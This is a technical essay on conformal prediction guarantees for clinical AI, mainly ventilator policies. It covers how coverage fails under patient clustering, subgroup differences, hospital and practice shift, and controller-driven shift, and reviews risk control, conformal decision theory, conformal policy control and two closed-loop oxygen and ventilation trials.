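Nobody has published $\rho$ for ConformalDQN. If it were 0.6 and all stays were equally long, the 23,605 windows would be equivalent to about 4,500 independent ones. In the worst case, with perfect correlation and every stay lasting either one window or 18, they would be equivalent to about 1,400. The standard deviation of coverage between calibrations would then be about 1 percentage point instead of 0.2, which is tolerable. The problem is bigger for a small hospital with 400 windows from 50 patients, where the standard deviation could be 5 points instead of 1.8.

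Dependence between windows also undermines the proof of coverage. Shuffling would separate neighbouring windows from the same patient, so the windows aren't exchangeable and the 85% average coverage no longer follows exactly from the proof.

Pooling windows also gives long stays more influence. Suppose 80 patients have 5 windows each and 20 patients have 18 each, and the prediction sets contain the clinician's choice in 75% of windows from the short stays and 96% of windows from the long stays. Coverage is 85% when averaged over windows but 79% when averaged over patients, with each patient weighted equally. A patient who dies on the first day has few windows, and so barely affects the pooled threshold.

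### Calibration by patient

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve part of this problem by giving every patient the same total weight. With $K$ calibration patients, $N_k$ windows from patient $k$ and scores $s_{k,i}$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{(K+1)N_k}\,\#\{i : s_{k,i}\le q\} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

With 19 calibration patients, each gets 5% of the weight, and the new patient gets the remaining 5%. A patient's weight is split equally among their windows, so each window gets 2.5% if the patient has two and 0.28% if the patient has 18. With this weighting, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if scores from different patients never tie, at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$. For $K = 2{,}927$ calibration patients, these limits differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

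*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes a simpler method that calibrates on one randomly drawn window from each patient. The selected windows are exchangeable if the patients are, but the method discards most of the data, so its threshold varies more. Repeating the draw many times and combining the results reduces this variation.

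In simulations by Lee and colleagues, both methods reached the 80% coverage target, and the weighted method was more conservative when there were few groups. With ten calibration groups of two observations, the weighted method had 85.5% coverage and the single draw had 81.8%. With 50 groups of five, the figures were 81.3% and 80.5%.

These methods provide coverage for a randomly chosen window from a new patient. The proof for the weighted method assumes that a patient's windows are interchangeable, but illness progresses over time. Clinicians' choices might be hardest to predict just after ventilation starts, in which case coverage would be lowest for the first decision.

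A designer who cares about that decision can calibrate using only each patient's first window. Each patient then contributes one window, so the ordinary guarantee applies if the patients are exchangeable. The same approach works for later windows, but fewer patients remain at each one. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to a new observation from a group that already has some observations, which is closer to what staff face on a patient's second day.

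Calibration by patient doesn't prevent misses from clustering in the same patients. With 85% average coverage and 18 windows per patient, about 95% of patients would have at least one miss if misses were independent. If the sets were instead always right or always wrong for a given patient, average coverage would still be 85%, but 15% of patients would have 18 misses in a row, which is much worse for them.

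### Low coverage in the patients who matter most

Suppose the sets contain the clinician's choice in 95% of windows from typical patients and 45% of windows from atypical ones. If atypical patients supply a fifth of the windows, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%. A guarantee of 85% coverage would hold, even though the filter would forbid 55% of the clinicians' choices for atypical patients.

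In the test by Eghbali and colleagues, about 20% of patients were outliers, and they accounted for 61,014 windows, 25% of the total. If coverage were 55% for the outliers' windows and 95% for the rest, pooled coverage would still be 85%. The actual rates for the two groups are unpublished.

A study of deaths in intensive care shows how extreme such differences can be. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals in eICU, a database of American intensive-care patients. Its models used first-day data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, and each conformal set could contain "death", "survival", both or neither.

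With one of the models, overall coverage was 89.5%, just under the 90% target. But among patients who died, the prediction sets contained "death" only 16.1% of the time. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could miss most deaths and still come close to its target.

The researchers then multiplied the model's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated. Coverage among patients who died rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four instead, it fell to 2.4%. Neither change affected how the model ranked patients by risk. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, so a hospital that monitored only the overall rate would have missed these shifts.

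### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

The 85% coverage is an average across patients, so it may not hold for the particular patient a doctor is treating. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out that a method with 95% coverage overall could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients was high enough to compensate. They also review a theorem that rules out a useful distribution-free guarantee for each individual patient.

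Suppose a method has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for essentially every patient state $x$, whatever the distribution of the data. If the states vary continuously, then for every state $x$ and every possible answer $y$,

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Every answer, however absurd, must therefore be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. For ConformalDQN with α = 0.15, the average set would need to contain about 292 of the 343 actions. That is no better than ignoring the patient and randomly listing every action 85% of the time and none the other 15%.

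The proof, given in a textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, compares the real patient population with a nearly identical one. The second population differs only in that a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of patients have exactly state $x$, and clinicians always give them setting $y$. Here $x$ can be any patient state, and $y$ is an unusual setting, such as a tidal volume above 15 mL/kg. The coverage guarantee must also hold for the second population, so the method's set for $x$ has to contain $y$ at least 85% of the time.

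However, a sample of $n$ patients from the second population includes one of these special patients with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, samples from the two populations are almost always indistinguishable, so the method must include $y$ about as often in the real population as in the second.

Hospitals round their measurements, so patient states aren't strictly continuous, but with 44 variables almost every state is unique, and no calibration set could contain enough exact repeats. The theorem no longer applies if researchers assume that clinicians treat very similar patients similarly. This assumption is often reasonable, but the resulting guarantee depends on it.

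A weaker goal is 85% coverage in every group that makes up at least 20% of cases. A method can achieve this by aiming for 97% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, that group's error rate would be at most 3%/20%, or 15%. For groups as small as 5% of cases, the overall target would have to be 99.25%. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can reach this goal with intervals much narrower than those produced by raising the overall target in this way.

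### A threshold for each group

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance. It calculates a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. If cases within a group are exchangeable, coverage in that group is at least $1-\alpha$.

For α = 0.15, a group needs at least six calibration cases, or its prediction sets will contain every possible answer. A stable threshold needs hundreds of independent cases. Splitting 2,927 calibration patients by five age bands, two sexes, four diagnoses and three levels of severity would create 120 groups, with an average of about 24 patients each.

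A separate threshold for ConformalDQN's outliers would have been feasible. If the random split spread the outliers evenly, the calibration set contains about 590. With one window per patient, the standard deviation of their coverage would be about 1.5 percentage points.

But the repair could make ConformalDQN less safe. If the filter covers only 45% of clinicians' choices for outlier patients, raising coverage to 85% means permitting settings to which the imitation network assigns lower probabilities. The filter would then be looser for the patients whose Q-values are least trustworthy.

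Groups can also depend on the outcome. A new patient's outcome is unknown, so the method checks each possible outcome against a threshold from past patients who had that outcome. When You and colleagues calibrated by both predicted risk and outcome, coverage among patients who died rose from 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both death and survival. The recalibration showed that the model couldn't identify most of the deaths.

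Coverage also depends on how patients are grouped for calibration. The same study tried separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, since staff order different tests for different patients. It then checked coverage across groups defined in this way by 83 to 106 measurements. For one model, coverage in the worst group was 11.6 points from the target on average. Calibrating by three levels of predicted risk reduced this gap to 2.0 points, although the sets were slightly larger.

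### New hospitals and new habits

Shift occurs when new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. A hospital may admit sicker patients, use different equipment or take measurements at different times. For a bound on clinicians' choices, a change in clinical practice is enough to cause shift, even if the patient population stays the same.

Suppose the sets contain the clinician's choice 95% of the time when clinicians follow an older habit and 45% of the time when they follow a newer one. If clinicians follow the older habit in 80% of calibration windows, coverage is 85%. If a new guideline cuts that share to 30%, coverage falls to 60%. The filter would keep favouring the older habit, even if there were good reasons for the change.

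The test of ConformalDQN couldn't show whether coverage fails as clinical practice changes. Its records span more than a decade, and a random split put the same mix of old and new practice in the calibration and test windows. A better test would calibrate on earlier years and measure coverage on the latest one.

In *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured coverage across two intensive-care databases for a different kind of prediction. They trained a model on 9,135 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV to predict whether a patient would die rapidly, recover or stay persistently ill. They calibrated a threshold for each class and tested the resulting prediction sets on 3,743 patients from eICU.

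| Intended error rate | Error, Boston | Error, eICU | Several answers including the right one, Boston | Several answers including the right one, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| 15% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 33.6% | 53.5% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 32.6% |

At an intended error rate of 10%, coverage fell only slightly after the move, mainly because the prediction sets grew. The share of patients whose set contained only the correct answer fell from 39.7% to 15.4%. At an intended error rate of 20%, the actual rate was seven percentage points too high overall and reached 32.4% among patients who recovered.

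Part of the loss may come from differences in the data rather than in the patients, because the two databases required different definitions of when sepsis began. A hospital that installed the model could face the same problem, since its records would also differ from Boston's.

The 89.5% coverage in the mortality study is more encouraging. The calibration and test hospitals were different, so thresholds from several hospitals can work well on average at new ones. But an average across hospitals, like an average across patients, can hide low coverage in some of them. If one hospital has 80% coverage and another of the same size has 100%, the pooled figure still meets the 90% target.

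You et al. found such cancellation in their results. For one model, using separate thresholds by measurement improved coverage by 1.9 points in the pooled data but by only about 0.5 points when they assessed each hospital separately, mostly because errors had cancelled out in the pooled data. For another model, coverage improved by 0.3 points in the pooled data but worsened slightly in the separate assessments, this time because pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group of patients is common. Chance could explain both figures for this second model.

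Other medical studies range from almost no loss to near-total failure:

- *Hospital stays:* *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) reports coverage of 93.5–95.6% for length of stay across hospitals of different sizes, owners and regions. This shows stability between types of hospital, which is weaker evidence than a test at an unfamiliar one.
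- *Sepsis deaths:* *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested predictions from gene activity on four held-out groups of patients. One model averaged 91.0% coverage against a 90% target, while others fell well short despite ranking patients competitively.
- *Kidney disease:* In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models with a 90% target all fell below 30% when moved to a small sample of MIMIC-IV patients. This was a deliberate stress test with very different data.

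The loss therefore depends on the model and on how much the new hospital differs, and a test at the original hospital can't predict it. None of these studies measured how often a set contains the ventilator setting that clinicians choose.

### What medical images add

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested several causes of coverage failure separately. They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three medical centres and calibrated on 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on new images from the same centres but not on images from two other centres. It also failed when they resampled the original test images to change the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue.

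Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new centres restored coverage. Calibrating with outcomes from the new patients did the same in the sepsis study based on gene activity. These results are good evidence that the conformal calculation still works after a shift if it is calibrated on representative cases.

In another test, with photographs of seven skin conditions, overall coverage was on target. Coverage was above the target for common moles but below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. As with deaths in intensive care, the errors were concentrated in rarer and more dangerous cases.

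These mechanisms apply to any conformal classifier, including ConformalDQN, but the size of the losses doesn't transfer to ventilator policies. Mehrtens and colleagues plot the losses for a two-class task, detecting tumours in tissue, where the shift came from differences between centres such as how they produce images. Ventilator policies have 343 actions, and a PEEP setting depends on a hospital's habits in a way that the presence of a tumour doesn't.

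Recalibration also takes longer for 90-day survival than for clinicians' choices. A thousand ventilator windows might come from only 125 patients, and windows from the same patient are not independent. A hospital with 500 ventilated patients a year would need two years to collect 1,000 independent cases, and practice could change in the meantime. Each case is complete when the window ends if the target is clinicians' choices, but for 90-day survival the hospital would have to wait three more months after the last patient.

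### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a different mix of patients at a new hospital without outcome data from that hospital. Like the methods for a new policy, it uses a weighted threshold, but it weights each calibration patient by the frequency of similar patients at the new hospital divided by their frequency in the calibration data.

Suppose 80% of calibration cases are typical and 20% are atypical, and ConformalDQN's threshold covers 95% of the typical cases and 45% of the atypical ones, or 85% overall. If the new hospital has equal numbers of each, the same threshold would give 70% coverage. Weighted calibration gives typical cases a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and atypical cases a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, then lowers the threshold until the weighted coverage reaches 85%.

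Calculating the weights requires only a description of the new hospital's patients, so the 90-day delay doesn't prevent it. But the method assumes that patients with the same recorded state have the same distribution of outcomes in both hospitals. For a bound on clinicians' choices, this assumption is false if the hospitals treat such patients differently. For a bound on survival, it is false if such patients have different chances of surviving, which a hospital can't check until the outcomes arrive. Estimating the weights from 44 variables also introduces errors.

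A different version corrects for a change in how common each outcome is. A hospital could use its death rate from past years for this. But the correction assumes that patients with a given outcome look the same in both places, and that assumption fails if better care changes which patients die.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take another approach. They let designers choose fixed weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, for example lower ones for older cases, and prove a limit on the loss of coverage:

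$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d(Z, Z^{i})}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

$Z$ is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the loss is zero.

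When cases are independent, $d(Z,Z^i)$ is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 older patients with $d_i = 0.10$ and 500 recent ones with $d_i = 0.01$. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 15.6 points, so an 85% target guarantees only 69.4%. If older patients get a weight of 0.05 and recent ones keep a weight of 1, the maximum drop is 4.8 points and the guarantee rises to 80.2%. However, the threshold then depends mostly on the 500 recent patients, so it varies more.

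In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The theorem covers any dependence or drift, which suits hospital data, but nobody knows the true distances, and with dozens of variables they could be so large that the limit is useless.

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the nonconformity scores, which are single numbers. A hospital can calculate these scores every four hours for clinicians' choices and check them for drift. It can't calculate them for 90-day survival until the outcomes are known, so the calibration set lacks the most recent patients, who should get the most weight.

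### Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, responds to misses directly. After each case, it updates the error rate used to set the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.15 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.15 to 0.1415, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it to 0.1515. If misses become common, the sets keep growing until the error rate returns to its target.

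Gibbs and Candès proved, without assuming exchangeability, that the average error approaches the target over time. In this example, it must be within 8.6 percentage points of 15% after 1,000 cases and within 0.9 points after 10,000. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the method could miss repeatedly for one deteriorating patient and make up for it with larger sets for the next few.

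The method is suited to bounding clinicians' choices, as long as clinicians still choose the settings themselves. Staff record each choice, so the method can adjust the threshold within hours of a new guideline. In ConformalDQN, however, it would permit rarer settings after a run of misses. If the misses came from a new kind of patient, the policy could choose from more settings just when its Q-values became less reliable.

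A correction based on 90-day survival would arrive about three months late. A hospital that ventilates two new patients a day would treat about 180 of them before it could confirm that the first had survived 90 days. Deaths also become known earlier than survivals, so a method that updated as soon as each outcome arrived would at first learn only from patients who died. To avoid this bias, it would have to wait the full 90 days for every patient. Designers could instead calibrate on a measure available within hours, such as blood oxygen, but a bound on blood oxygen wouldn't bound the risk of death.

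## What can go wrong when a controller acts on the bound?

A bound can have the right coverage on hospital records and still be unreliable when a controller acts on it. Calibration checks each bound against what happened under clinicians' care, but the controller acts on the most favorable of many bounds. It repeats this every few hours, changing the patient's condition each time.

### Picking the best-looking bound

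Suppose a controller calculates a lower bound on the patient's expected outcome for each of 20 settings, and each bound is correct 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. As with Q-values, picking the highest bound favours those that are too high.

The effect is strongest when the settings are about equally good. In an invented example, all 20 settings have a true value of 0.50, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each lower bound is the estimate minus 0.164. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 0.187 above the true value, so its lower bound averages 0.52. That bound exceeds the true value 64% of the time. If one setting were far better than the rest, the controller would nearly always pick it, and the error rate would stay near 5%.

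Real errors are rarely independent. A faulty blood pressure reading could raise all 20 bounds at once. The chance that at least one bound fails could be anywhere from 5%, if they always fail together, to 100%, if no two ever do.

Designers can protect against every case by dividing the error rate by the number of settings. With 20 settings and an overall error rate of 5%, each bound gets an error rate of 0.25%, and a finite conformal threshold at that rate needs at least 399 calibration cases. With VentAI's 343 settings, the rate is 0.015% and the minimum is 6,859 cases, while ConformalDQN's calibration set has 2,927 patients.

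The same bias affects the choice between whole policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural procedure in which a designer estimates the risk of every candidate policy and deploys the least conservative one that looks safe. This favours policies whose risk is underestimated, so the chosen policy is probably riskier than it appears.

### Eighteen decisions in three days

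A controller that acts every four hours makes 18 decisions for a patient who spends 72 hours on a ventilator. If each bound has 95% coverage and misses are independent, the chance that all 18 bounds hold is $0.95^{18}$, or about 0.40. At ConformalDQN's 85% coverage, the chance is about 0.05.

Dependence between misses can change these figures a lot. At 95% per decision, the chance that all 18 bounds hold for a patient could be anywhere from 10%, if no patient has more than one miss, to 95%, if the same 5% of patients have all the misses. Clustering also produces long runs of misses, which are especially dangerous under automatic control because the controller applies each bad setting to a patient already affected by the last one.

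A designer can instead ask for coverage of the whole stay. Each calibration patient then contributes one score, the worst from their 18 decisions, and a threshold set in the usual way covers all 18 decisions for 95% of patients on average. This requires larger sets. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) calls such simultaneous coverage hard to satisfy and, for many decision systems, excessive, because some misses do not change what the controller does.

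### Patients that the controller creates

The calibration windows come from patients whom clinicians were treating. Once a controller takes over, its earlier settings affect which conditions it meets later.

In a hypothetical example, a controller prefers lower PEEP than clinicians do. In the calibration data, 5% of windows come from patients whose lungs have partly collapsed after a long period of low PEEP. The bound's coverage is 57% in those windows and 97% in the rest, or 95% overall. If the controller's choices raise the share of these windows to 30%, coverage falls to 85%. The controller may also produce conditions that no calibration window contains, and the calibration gives no information about those.

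This shift is harder to correct than the shift caused by moving to a new hospital. Weighted conformal prediction requires a description of the new patients, but nobody can describe the conditions a controller will produce until the controller has run. A simulator could predict them, but its predictions would only be as good as its model of the patient.

Automatic control also removes the data needed for a bound on clinicians' choices. When the machine chooses the settings, staff no longer record a choice to compare with ConformalDQN's set, so nobody can measure the set's coverage or correct it with adaptive conformal inference. A hospital could leave some patients under manual control to collect this data, but those patients' conditions would again result from clinicians' choices rather than the controller's.

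### When some misses are fatal

Coverage gives every miss the same weight, so a prediction set that fails to warn of a brief dip in oxygen lowers it as much as one that fails to warn of a cardiac arrest.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and other researchers introduced in 2022, replaces the count of misses with a loss between 0 and 1. It sets a control parameter $\lambda$, where a higher value means bolder decisions. In the form that Lekeufack and colleagues give, the threshold is the largest $\lambda$ for which

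$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda) \;\le\; \varepsilon - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}$$

Here $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss in calibration case $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest average loss the user accepts. If the cases are exchangeable and the loss never falls as $\lambda$ rises, the expected loss for a new case is at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a controller hands over to staff whenever its predicted risk exceeds $\lambda$. A missed cardiac arrest has a loss of 1 and a missed dip in oxygen has a loss of 0.1. With 99 calibration patients and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the total loss across those patients can be at most 4. So $\lambda$ can rise until, for example, the controller has missed three arrests and ten dips. Ordinary coverage would count these as 13 equal misses.

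The result depends heavily on the weights. An average loss of 0.05 could mean missed arrests in 5% of patients or missed dips in half of them, and doctors and patients would have to decide whether those are equally bad. A low limit also requires many calibration cases. Keeping the average loss below 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999, and with exactly 999, none may have any loss.

The requirement that a bolder choice never reduces the loss suits an alarm threshold but not a ventilator setting such as PEEP, which can injure the lung when it is too low or too high. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to losses that break this requirement by searching from the safest value of $\lambda$ towards bolder ones and stopping at the first failure. Their guarantee adds to $\varepsilon$ an allowance that grows with how sharply the loss changes with $\lambda$ and with how much one calibration case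 can move the threshold.

A more basic obstacle is that the formula needs the loss at every value of $\lambda$. Researchers can calculate this for the alarm from past records, because the alarm threshold doesn't alter what happened to those patients. For ventilator settings, they would need to know how each patient would have done under settings that weren't used. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that this limits where the method can work.

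### Adjusting caution after every loss

Lekeufack and colleagues' main method, conformal decision theory, avoids this need by learning while the controller runs. After each decision, the controller observes a loss $\ell_t$ and updates its boldness:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

This has the same form as the update in adaptive conformal inference, but it changes the decision itself instead of a prediction set. For example, in an oxygen controller, $\lambda$ could set how readily the controller lowers the flow, and the loss could be 1 if the patient's oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen) drops below 88% in the next minute. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, a drop lowers $\lambda$ by 0.098 and a minute without one raises it by 0.002, so it takes 49 minutes without a drop to offset a single drop.

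The guarantee requires the controller to be "eventually safe". There must be some value $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ cautious enough that, if $\lambda$ stays at or below it for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens. The average loss after $t \ge K$ decisions is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

The proof adds up the updates to $\lambda$. The average loss can exceed $\varepsilon$ only to the extent that $\lambda$ has fallen from its starting value, and $\lambda$ can't fall more than $K\eta$ below the safe value, because by then the losses no longer lower it.

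None of this assumes exchangeability, so the guarantee still holds under the new conditions that the controller creates, which is an advantage over calibration on old records. But the guarantee is weak at first. If $\lambda$ starts 1 above the safe value and $K$ is 5, the extra term is $15/t$. The limit on the average loss is then 0.85 after 18 decisions, which is useless, and 0.03 after 1,500. A controller that observes a loss every minute makes 1,500 decisions in 25 hours, within one patient's stay, but one that decides every four hours needs 83 patients with full 72-hour stays, and the guarantee then applies to the average over all of them.

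If the loss were 90-day survival, the feedback would come three months late, and nobody could tell from one death which of 18 decisions had been wrong. The controller also could not be eventually safe at a low $\varepsilon$, since many patients in intensive care die whatever the staff do. A loss based on keeping oxygen saturation in range would suit the controller better, but some patients stay below 88% even on pure oxygen, and a more cautious controller could not prevent that.

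Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a robot crossing a busy square, a factory conveyor belt and stock trading. With a step size close to zero, the robot adapted too slowly and collided with pedestrians. A limit on the average loss over a long run allows early accidents like these.

### Choosing for the worst case in a set

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask how someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes should act on a prediction set. They propose finding each action's worst result across the answers in the set, then choosing the action whose worst result is best.

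Suppose the set for a patient with breathing failure contains pneumonia and heart failure. The table gives invented scores, out of 100, for how well each treatment would work. Diuretics are drugs that remove fluid.

| Treatment | If pneumonia | If heart failure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Diuretics | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Both | 75 | 70 | 70 |

The rule chooses both treatments, with a promised score of at least 70. If the model gave pneumonia a probability of 90%, antibiotics alone would have the better average, 84 against 74.5, but would risk a score of 30. Writing $u(a,y)$ for the score of action $a$ when the truth is $y$, and $\nu$ for the promised score, the guarantee is

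$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because the score can fall below the promised value only when the set misses the true diagnosis. This also solves the selection problem, because one set covers the diagnosis however many treatments are compared. The controller can compare 3 treatments or 343 without raising the error rate. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better worst case when only the set's marginal coverage is known. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, designs the sets to maximize the average promised score.

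The method requires a known score for every combination of action and truth, and calibration cases in which the truth is known. It also assumes that the action doesn't change the truth. This holds for a diagnosis but not for a patient's survival, which depends on the ventilator setting. Designers could let $y$ stand for the patient's response to all 343 settings, but the records show the response to only one.

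A more workable choice would be a property that staff can measure at the bedside, such as lung stiffness. A physiological model would then calculate the score for each setting, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that model. It would also cover only one decision at a time and, like other marginal guarantees, could fail mostly in the sickest patients.

### Limiting the distance from a safe policy

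Conformal Policy Control starts from a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk the user already accepts and limits how far a new policy $\pi$ may depart from it. The combined policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

A small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy, and a large one reproduces the new policy. Suppose clinicians choose settings A, B and C for 70%, 25% and 5% of similar patients, and the new policy would choose them for 10%, 30% and 60%. With $\beta = 2$, the three minimums are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives 20%, 60% and 20%.

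To choose $\beta$, the algorithm reweights the safe policy's past cases and estimates the risk of each combined policy:

1. It starts with a very small $\beta$ and raises it step by step.
2. At each step, it weights every past case by the combined policy's probability for the recorded action, divided by the safe policy's.
3. It adds one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
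4. It stops when the weighted average loss exceeds the tolerance α, and keeps the last $\beta$ that passed.

If 1,000 past patients had a harm rate of 4% on A, 6% on B and 20% on C, the clinicians' harm rate is 5.3%. The weighted estimate is 8.8% at $\beta = 2$ and 15.2% for the full new policy. With a tolerance of 10%, the search stops at $\beta$ of about 3, where C's share is 27%.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α plus an allowance for how much $\beta$ would change if one calibration case were different. Their analysis includes the search, so the guarantee applies to the selected policy and accounts for the bias from choosing between policies.

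An intensive-care unit could meet some of the conditions. Any policy whose risk is within the tolerance qualifies as the safe policy, so a hospital could use its clinicians' current practice and set α slightly above its current death rate. The guarantee would then be that the death rate stays below α on average, which is modest but meaningful. The feedback can also come from past records, so nobody has to wait 90 days between decisions.

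The condition on probabilities is harder to meet. The weights require the exact probability that the safe policy would choose each action. When the safe policy is what clinicians do, researchers can only estimate these probabilities, and the estimates leave out unrecorded reasons for treatment. The safe policy must also give some probability to every action that the new policy might choose. A unit that already used an automatic device could meet both conditions if the device varied its settings at random within safe limits and logged the probabilities. This would in effect be a trial and would need the usual consent and ethical review.

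Conformal Policy Control also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable when the actions change, but on a ventilator, earlier actions alter later situations. Designers could treat the whole stay as a single action made of 18 settings, but then the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the clinicians' multiply across the settings. A policy that is twice as likely as clinicians to choose its setting at every step has a combined ratio of $2^{18}$, or 262,144. Capping that ratio at 3 would leave the sequence almost as rare as it was under the clinicians.

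Prinster and colleagues presented their method at the ICML conference in 2026. They tested it on filtering false claims from answers to medical questions, choosing training data and designing molecule-like sequences. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became infeasible, while the controlled versions kept that rate near the chosen limit. This is good evidence that the calculation works when every probability is known. Prinster and colleagues warn that the guarantee is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation, which is what matters at the bedside.

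### What existing closed-loop devices do

Hospitals already have machines that adjust breathing support without waiting for staff, though these use no conformal bound. Results from two large randomised trials of them appeared in 2026.

The SAVE-O2 AI trial tested the O2matic PRO100, which reads oxygen saturation from a finger sensor and adjusts the flow of oxygen to a mask or nasal tube. For up to 72 hours, either the device or staff adjusted the oxygen given to each of 300 patients at four American hospitals. *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* (Douin et al., *JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026) reports the results.

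The ACTiVE trial, published in *JAMA* as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), compared an automatic ventilator mode called INTELLiVENT with manual ventilation under a strict protocol. The analysis included 1,201 adults in seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland.

| Trial and measure | Automatic | Staff |
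|---|---|---|
| SAVE-O2 AI: time with saturation of 90–96% | 85% | 63% |
| SAVE-O2 AI: time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| SAVE-O2 AI: time above 96% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| SAVE-O2 AI: needed stronger breathing support | 14 of 152 | 11 of 148 |
| SAVE-O2 AI: died in hospital by day 28 | 4 of 152 | 5 of 148 |
| ACTiVE: median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| ACTiVE: died by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% |
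| ACTiVE: had severely low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| ACTiVE: needed rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The oxygen device clearly kept saturation in range better than staff did, mostly by avoiding too much oxygen. But the patients in the trial were much less ill than the patients for whom ventilator policies would be used. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, notes that only 24% were in intensive care and that the trial excluded anyone about to need a ventilator. The trial was also too small to detect a difference in deaths.

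Each patient wore two sensors, and the device's advantage was 28 percentage points when measured by the sensor that controlled it but 14 when measured by the hospital's own. The independent measurement is a fairer test because a controller pushes its own sensor's reading towards the target, including any error in that reading. A bound calibrated on good readings would not have prevented what happened to one sleeping patient, when a poor signal led the device to raise the flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute and a nosebleed followed.

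In ACTiVE, the automatic mode did not increase ventilator-free days or survival. Differences in low oxygen and rescue treatment favoured it but were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ventilation quality also favoured it, but The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, another appraisal, notes that this measure came from only 13% of patients. It adds that the trial compared the automatic mode with expert care under a protocol, so the device might help more in hospitals with fewer specialists.

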